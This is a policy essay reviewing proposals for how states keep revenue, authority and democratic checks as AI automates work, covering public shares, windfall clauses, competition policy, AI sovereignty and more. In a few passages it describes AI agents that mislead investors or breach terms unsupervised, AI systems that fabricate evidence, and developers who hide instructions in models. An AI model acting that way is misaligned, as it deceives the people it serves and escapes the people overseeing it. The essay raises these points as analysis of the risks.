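A government that owns shares in AI companies can live on the dividends and may need its citizens less, as rentier states do. If each resident instead held $20,500 of AI stock in a personal account, the government would have to tax the income to get any of it, so it would still need people to file returns and accept the rates. People would also have some money that did not depend on the next budget.

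Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a companion to Amodei's essay, proposes opening existing government-backed investment accounts to more people and letting the accounts hold shares in AI companies directly. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, which buy shares across the whole stock market. Allowing direct holdings may matter less than it appears, because index funds already invest heavily in companies that are spending on AI. Seven such technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and index funds would normally buy OpenAI and Anthropic too once they had joined the indexes.

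Poor people would have the most reason to sell the shares in their personal accounts, and richer people could buy them cheaply. A rule against selling would prevent this, but the owners could then use only the dividends. The government could also still tax or freeze the accounts, so having them would make it harder for the government to neglect citizens, but not impossible.

### Shares with veto rights

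Voting rights in a company can be separated from a claim on its profits. A "golden share" lets a government veto certain decisions even if it owns almost none of the company. The US government got one in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. The share pays no dividend but lets the government block plant closures and a headquarters move. A few months later, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after officials reportedly threatened to use the share.

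For an AI company, the list of decisions might include moving its models abroad, selling control to a foreign buyer, or cutting off public services that use its systems. The government could get such rights without paying for a large stake, and would care less about the share price.

A veto can stop a merger because the company has to announce it. It is much less useful against a company that quietly gives a ministry a worse version of its model, as Carvalho fears, because there is no decision to veto. Licensing could do much the same by law and would cover every company, including those that never gave the government a share. Golden shares are therefore most useful as a stopgap where a government needs a company's consent anyway, for example when it approves a takeover.

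### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a model in which one or more private companies develop AGI and people and governments all over the world buy shares in them. The host government regulates the companies but gives up some of its power to seize them. Bostrom considers the present system a rough version of this model. He mainly wants to resist nationalisation, and is more worried that a government will take over an AI company than that the company will escape government control.

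The company could have several classes of shares. In one example, all shares carry equal rights to profits, but each Class A share has 1 vote, each Class B share 10 and each Class C share 1,000. With 100 million A shares, 10 million B shares and 1 million C shares, the C shareholders would get less than 1 per cent of the profits and cast 83 per cent of the votes. Bostrom suggests that anyone could buy A shares, while only citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI could buy the others. Founders and other key parties might get the C shares. Very few people could therefore control a widely owned company, although Bostrom would prefer both ownership and control to be spread widely.

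Several measures would make the deal last. The United States, as host, would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares, ideally in laws and treaties. Rich and powerful people at home and abroad would own shares, which would give them a personal reason to defend the company's property rights. The company would also put many of its data centres in other countries. If the United States broke its promises, those countries could seize the data centres there, or use a technical lock that let several parties jointly disable the hardware.

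Bostrom argues that this would also be fairer than nationalisation. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, worldwide share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. An American national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8 per cent of the world's people would have none. The comparison assumes that AI shares would be spread as widely as shares in general, but their score would probably be higher because founders and early investors already own much of the leading companies.

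The model's drawback for a host government that wants to keep its economic role is that the government would give up its strongest threats while its cooperation was still valuable, and a promise not to impose punitive taxes could later prevent it from replacing lost wage taxes. It could still impose ordinary taxes on profits and safety rules, including an order to stop development. Smaller countries would do better from this arrangement than from most others, since buying shares and hosting data centres would give them income from AI and bargaining power, which few of them have now.

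### Windfall clauses

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the idea in 2020. A company might promise 20 per cent of any profits above 1 per cent of world output. With world output at about $120 trillion, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion a year. A company that made $2 trillion in profit would owe $160 billion, 20 per cent of the $800 billion above the threshold, or about $20 for each person in the world.

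Companies might agree to this early because each is unlikely to earn that much. If a company thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of owing $160 billion, the promise costs it about $1.6 billion on average, and it gains goodwill at once. Once it has earned the money, the same promise would cost the full $160 billion, so a deal would be harder to get.

Korinek and Lockwood list windfall clauses with wealth funds as preparatory measures, and value both for the same insurance. But they describe the clauses as voluntary, so their value depends on how well they can be enforced. A company could keep its reported profits below the threshold for payment by reinvesting them or moving them to an affiliate. Enforcement also requires that someone have the right to sue.

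OpenAI's own history with such arrangements is discouraging. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with any further profit going to its non-profit parent. In 2025, when the company had become one of the most valuable in the world and needed more capital, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the company but lost its claim to all profit above the cap. Officials in Delaware and California reviewed the change and allowed it.

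### Publicly owned compute

A government could also own data centres, which would reduce its reliance on a few suppliers and let it keep essential services running during a dispute. Britain, the European Union and the United States already provide some publicly funded computing power, mainly for research.

A government without the money to build data centres could ask for computing power in exchange for a permit. Five per cent of a 1-gigawatt data centre would be 50 megawatts, enough to run about 4,000 servers with eight AI chips each, not counting power for cooling. This has an advantage over a tax on profits, because the company cannot move the computing power to a tax haven. The computing power also becomes more useful as AI improves, since the same chips can do more work.

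But chips wear out and become obsolete. With depreciation of 15 per cent a year, a $10 billion public data centre would lose $1.5 billion of its value in the first year, and a government that postponed replacements to save money would soon fall behind. The government would also need its own staff and models that nobody else could withdraw, because a company that operated the government's share of the data centre and supplied the model could still switch both off.

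### Competition policy

Carvalho fears a concentration of economic power and calls competition policy "a critical tool" against it, along with changes to political institutions. Rules against mergers and exclusive contracts would keep rivals in business, and a right to move data between suppliers would make it easier for customers to switch. These rules work better early, because once a company has combined its models, chips and power stations and its customers have rebuilt their operations around them, breaking it up would disrupt everyone who relies on it.

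Competition would also strengthen the state as a customer, as it did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Public ownership can weaken a government's incentive to promote competition. Competition lowers prices and therefore profits, so a government that owned half of the AI industry would bear much of the loss. Promoting competition would probably still be worthwhile, since customers would gain what shareholders lost, but officials who had promised voters a dividend might disagree. Bostrom's model has a similar tension, because in the version with a single leading company, the government would waive antitrust enforcement and let the company buy its competitors.

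More competition would not stop wealthy owners from withdrawing from the rest of the economy. Competition among robot makers would lower the price of robots, making it easier for a rich family to stop buying from other people. To get anything from that family, a government would need a claim on its land or machines, and would do best to establish that claim before the robots arrived.

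## What happens to democracy, law and relations between states

A government would keep its economic role if it secured a claim on AI companies' income and could still give those companies orders, but its citizens might then lose the means to restrain it. If it lacked either the income or the authority, it might become too weak to protect them.

### The narrow corridor

In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only where the state and society are both strong and roughly balanced. A very weak state, which they call an "absent Leviathan", cannot keep order or protect anyone's rights. A "despotic Leviathan" is strong enough to suppress its citizens. A free country stays in the corridor between the two because its citizens demand effective government and resist officials who go too far.

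In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) ask how AGI would affect this balance. They think the corridor is narrow partly because governments and private groups both keep trying to gain power, and partly because new technology can suddenly favour one side. They cite research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democratic governments then adapted by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining.

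AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, which the political scientist James Scott called "legibility". AGI could analyse payments, messages and camera footage in enough detail to show officials almost everything people do. But it could also help private groups create financial structures and false identities that officials could not see through. Electronic payments have already helped to suppress black markets in countries like India, while cryptocurrencies have given money launderers new options.

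Either change could happen before automation is complete. Surveillance and policing do not require machines that can run farms and factories, and private groups could overwhelm a government if AGI spread to them faster than to officials.

Bullock and colleagues offer no way to tell how close a country is to either edge. They also treat society mostly as a single counterweight to the state, although AI companies might gain power while ordinary citizens lose it. A government could then be despotic towards its citizens and still be unable to restrain the companies that supply its AI.

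### Decisions, agencies and elections

Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to change government through three channels, one of which is the decisions of individual officials. For example, several AI agents could do a policy analyst's work by checking regulations, reading case law and contacting outsiders for data, and a person would then approve or reject the result. This could make government fairer. The US tax authority's software singles out people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules to check. A more capable system could allow for people's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich.

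However, a government cannot punish an AI system as it can an official, and if many agencies used the same model, it could repeat the same mistake in all of them. Cheap monitoring could lead to what Bullock and colleagues call "perfect enforcement" of laws that officials have always applied leniently. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator recalled Tesla's self-driving software because it rolled through stop signs, as human drivers regularly do at empty junctions. Such cases might persuade legislatures to repeal outdated rules, but until they did, people could face penalties for minor offences that the police now ignore.

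AGI could also change how government agencies are structured. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, a central computer system makes routine decisions and few officials deal with the public. With AGI, such a system could also decide complicated cases, and do so faster and more consistently. But whoever set the system's goals would control choices that thousands of officials once made. Bullock and colleagues consider such concentrated control incompatible with a free society.

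The last channel is democratic input. An AI model of a citizen's political views, or "digital twin", could answer public consultations or even vote on that person's behalf. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin that was right 99 per cent of the time might be a reasonable proxy for someone too busy to take part. But if 50 million people voted through such twins, 500,000 votes would be wrong. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but errors that all favoured one party could decide a close election, which would give the supplier of the twins great power. People might also lose something by no longer taking part themselves.

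All three changes are possible during partial automation because most government work is desk work, but they are unlikely to be quick. In one trial that Bullock and colleagues cite, a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department had no clear process for acting on the findings.

### Proposals for staying in the corridor

Bullock and colleagues propose technical safeguards, such as encryption that lets an agency analyse data without seeing anyone's records, and more research into how AI models reach their decisions. They want people to work alongside AI in public agencies, with elected officials overseeing both. They also suggest using AI to consult millions of citizens at once, and testing new institutions locally before a crisis forces governments to adopt them nationally.

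Their best existing example is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts. The system favours notes supported by people from different political sides, and anyone can inspect its code.

The proposal for joint work between people and AI is harder to carry out. Bullock and colleagues themselves say that good government would practically require automation once AI could do most tasks better and more cheaply. An official who had to review 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, and would probably approve nearly all of them. A legislature that wanted officials to judge the recommendations for themselves would have to pay for more officials than the work appeared to need.

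### The case for competing providers

Some people would welcome a smaller state. The architect Patrik Schumacher, in *Pathways towards a stateless world*, advocates anarcho-capitalism, which would eventually replace the state with voluntary arrangements. People would choose who protected them and settled their disputes, and could switch providers if dissatisfied. The Foundation for American Innovation essay on private policing and courts does not endorse abolishing the state, but it points out that contracts, reputation and competition can restrain a company. Communities could also offer different combinations of rights and services.

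A more modest version keeps the state but lets companies set more of the rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) argues that young firms could try out their own standards for sharing data and using AI, and that others would copy the ones that worked. It acknowledges that this requires a highly competitive market.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier explains how AI could make many regulations unnecessary. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours could reach a private deal if bargaining were cheap. Finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them is usually expensive, so governments impose a general rule instead. *The Coasean Singularity?* also predicts that AI agents will greatly reduce these costs.

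In one of Krier's examples, an AI agent for a family whose child has asthma asks delivery lorries to pay for using the street. Each lorry's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route. In another example, homeowners privately state the lowest payment they would accept in return for a new building nearby, and software combines their answers into one offer to the developer. Krier would still give everyone an equal vote on fundamental community decisions. This kind of bargaining requires capable AI agents but not near-full automation.

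The outcome of such bargaining depends on who has which rights at the start. Suppose a factory would gain $2 million a year by polluting more, and 10,000 residents would each accept $150 to put up with it. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory must pay them at least $1.5 million. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents would have to pay it at least $2 million, or $200 each, to prevent the extra pollution. If they can afford only $20 each, they get the pollution and no money. AI agents can make either deal cheaper to reach, but a legislature or court has to decide who holds the right.

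Competition also protects people only while they can leave. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that AI users should be able to take their accumulated data to another provider, as they can now keep a phone number when they change carriers. *The Hive or the Archipelago* similarly argues that even wealthy people who move between countries should want many nation states to survive, because if only one were left, it would not have to compete for them and could treat them as subjects again.

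Competition between jurisdictions can also favour companies over residents. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* describes a race to the bottom wherever firms can easily choose which laws apply to them. Delaware, where many American companies register, gets about a third of its revenue from taxes on them, so it has a strong reason to please them.

A patchwork of small private jurisdictions might not last anyway. Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the narrow corridor paper, argues in an earlier essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series that they would be vulnerable to conquest and would have to merge, raise armies and make treaties, much as Europe's small principalities did when they became nation states. He adds that individual rights have historically depended on strong central governments. Switzerland is very decentralised but has strong common institutions, while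 Afghanistan's weak state left an opening for the Taliban.

### People with nothing to offer a provider

A private provider needs customers who can pay. Suppose it costs $3,000 a year to protect a person, settle their disputes and give them basic health care. Competition can bring the price down to $3,000 but no further, so someone with no income still couldn't afford it. Today that person might find work, but under near-full automation most people without capital would have little to sell. The 10,000 owners in *The benevolence of the butcher* could serve only each other.

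This objection holds only if automation is nearly complete and ownership of the machines is concentrated. Under partial automation, most people would still have wages to spend, although those who had lost their jobs might not. If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, people could pay providers from their dividends even without wages.

A government could also give everyone money to spend on private services. It would then need enough power to tax the owners of capital, and enough independence from the providers to make them accept poor customers. AI might make basic services so cheap that charity could pay for them, but people would then depend on the donors' goodwill.

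### Officials, soldiers and employees who can refuse

Today, both a strong state and a private provider need people willing to carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues fear that autonomous weapons would remove this restraint on governments. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) extends the argument to every large organisation. Employees can refuse an order, resign or tell outsiders, and leaders often avoid wrongdoing because they expect someone to do so.

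Fisher's most famous example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre in 1983, who judged that a warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. Fisher credits him with refusing to launch nuclear weapons against the United States, but Petrov had no order to launch. The case still illustrates the value of a person who can question a machine's warning.

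Illegal plans are also easier to keep secret when fewer people are involved. Suppose a plan needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that all of them stay silent is about 0.6 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only three people need to know, the chance rises to about 86 per cent.

The same applies to companies. Today, an AI company that wanted to give a ministry a worse version of its model would need engineers to build it, and one of them might warn the ministry. If AI did the engineering, only the executives might know. Fisher notes that some AI companies already limit which technical staff can use their newest systems. Boards of directors and regulators also rely on employees to report what executives conceal. Without those reports, they could keep their formal powers but not know when to use them. Similarly, an automated news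 company would have no reporters to object if its owner and a politician agreed to suppress a story.

People's refusal to carry out abusive orders has always been an unreliable protection. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters, but the government replaced him and the troops went in. Employees can also use their discretion to take bribes or obstruct an elected government. Automating their work would reduce these problems, but it would also remove the people who might refuse the worst orders when other protections have failed.

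People could lose the power to refuse orders during partial automation, but this requires AI that reliably obeys whoever controls it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a private group could build an automated army from scratch. The group would also need advanced robots and the factories to make them.

### Building refusal into machines

Fisher proposes requiring government AI to obey the constitution and refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers must. In a fictional example, a president asks the FBI's AI to investigate his political opponents, and it refuses. When the president then claims that one of them is a terrorist and has foreign AI systems fabricate evidence, the FBI's AI agrees to investigate. Congress controls a separate AI system that reviews every request, and that system raises the alarm.

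Congress could also suspend payments for the executive's computing power. Several independent AI systems would check how companies trained a model, to prevent developers from hiding instructions in it. If the systems found nothing wrong, they would delete what they had seen. Fisher wants these checks to begin while people still build AI, so that the first automated inspectors can be trusted.

These checks would work only if legislators wanted to use them. A majority from the president's own party could ignore the warnings or weaken the reviewing system. A model that can refuse its commander also gives power to whoever decides what it should refuse. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic having this power when the company limited how the military could use Claude. Refusals would be easier to defend if a court or legislature had set the rules in public, but a company would still have to train the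 model to follow them.

### When AI agents use and make law

An AI system that refuses unlawful orders has to interpret the law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to be subject to the law, use it, and help write and enforce it. In one example, a company founder tells several agents to research a market, design a product and prepare a pitch to investors, and does not supervise them. One agent might breach a website's terms while collecting data, and another might mislead investors about future sales. The agents are not legal persons, and it may be difficult to hold the founder liable for acts nobody ordered.

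AI agents would also need contracts, and sometimes courts to enforce them, so they could increase demand for the state's legal services. But people might be less willing to accept laws that machines wrote and other machines applied, because many theories trace the legitimacy of law to its human origins. Kolt thinks legal rules might become more centralised and brittle.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous AI has power that does not come from the law or the state, and that as this power spreads, governments become less able to control it and sometimes remain only as customers. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic's models withdrawn within hours, which is evidence against this for now. The claim would be more plausible under full automation, when AI-run companies might deal mainly with each other. The liability and legitimacy problems that Kolt describes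 can arise during partial automation.

### Voters during the transition

Mass unemployment could damage democracy long before machines did nearly all the work, though it would not necessarily end it. Dorrell notes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that German unemployment was just over 30 per cent in 1933, the year Hitler took power, and that trust in political institutions fell in Greece, Spain and Portugal during the eurozone crisis. But democracy survived in those three southern European countries, and in the United States, where unemployment was about 25 per cent in 1933.

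People can still resist while automation is partial. American dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment after a strike, and Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scripts. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, but voters can continue to act after that.

### Countries that host AI companies and countries that buy from them

A country that hosts leading AI companies can tax their profits, inspect their models and decide which foreigners may use them. A country that only buys AI has fewer choices, and it can become dependent on foreign suppliers even if only some work is automated. If its hospitals and tax offices run on a foreign model, its government may hesitate to fine or tax the supplier, and another government can cut off the service, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

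Countries with large markets are better protected. Inference Magazine points out that companies need to do business in major jurisdictions even if they can register elsewhere. The European Union can therefore set conditions that a country of five million people could not. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* describes Canada's June 2026 AI strategy as a middle way between European regulation and the American preference for innovation. A middle-sized country can keep its own rules only if suppliers would rather follow them than leave.

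Near-full automation could greatly widen the gap between countries. If automated industry doubled every year, as Binder estimates it could, a country that started three years late would have one-eighth of the leader's automated industry until growth slowed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that leading countries could make a temporary advantage permanent by seizing resources that nobody has yet exploited.

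Self-sufficient countries would also have less to lose from a war with their trading partners. Fisher fears that dictatorships would gain the most, because they could take electricity and computing power from their citizens. He estimates that North Korea could generate three times as much power as the United States does now by covering its whole territory with solar panels. But it would first have to make or import the panels and enough chips to use the power, so this threat requires near-full automation and supplies that North Korea does not have.

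### National AI capacity

These dangers have led many governments to seek "AI sovereignty". *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier 2025, Lawfare) defines it as domestic control over the data, computing power, skilled people and energy that AI needs. In the strong form, all of these come from within the country, while the weak form allows trusted allies to control some of them.

The main argument for national AI capacity is that foreign suppliers may become unavailable. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 countries nearly unrestricted access to American chips, limited access for most others and effectively barred adversaries. The Trump administration later rescinded the rule, but governments had seen how quickly their access could change. Many countries also want models that work well in their own languages, since AI trained mostly on English performs worse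 in Arabic, Thai or Punjabi.

Frazier argues that the world would be worse off if every country pursued the strong form. Governments would favour a few national companies and spend most of the money on weapons and intelligence, leaving less for medicine, education and climate research. Scientists would share less of their work across borders. Each country's defensive preparations would alarm the others, which could start the arms race that governments feared.

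Frazier suggests that governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, such as 5 per cent, into independent funds for public uses of AI. More ambitiously, countries could agree to share AI technology unless they had a specific security reason to withhold it, and to give greater access to countries that accepted inspections.

Even the United States cannot achieve strong sovereignty over AI for now, because it relies on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. A smaller country would do better to decide which services it must keep running. It could run freely available models on its own computers for hospitals, courts and tax offices, and buy the best foreign AI for everything else. That would protect essential services for several years if a supplier withdrew, and would cost far less than trying to build a leading model.

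Under near-full automation, this would no longer be enough. A country that depended on foreign companies for robots and chips as well as software could lose most of its production in a dispute. It would therefore have a much stronger reason to build its own industry or share one with allies.
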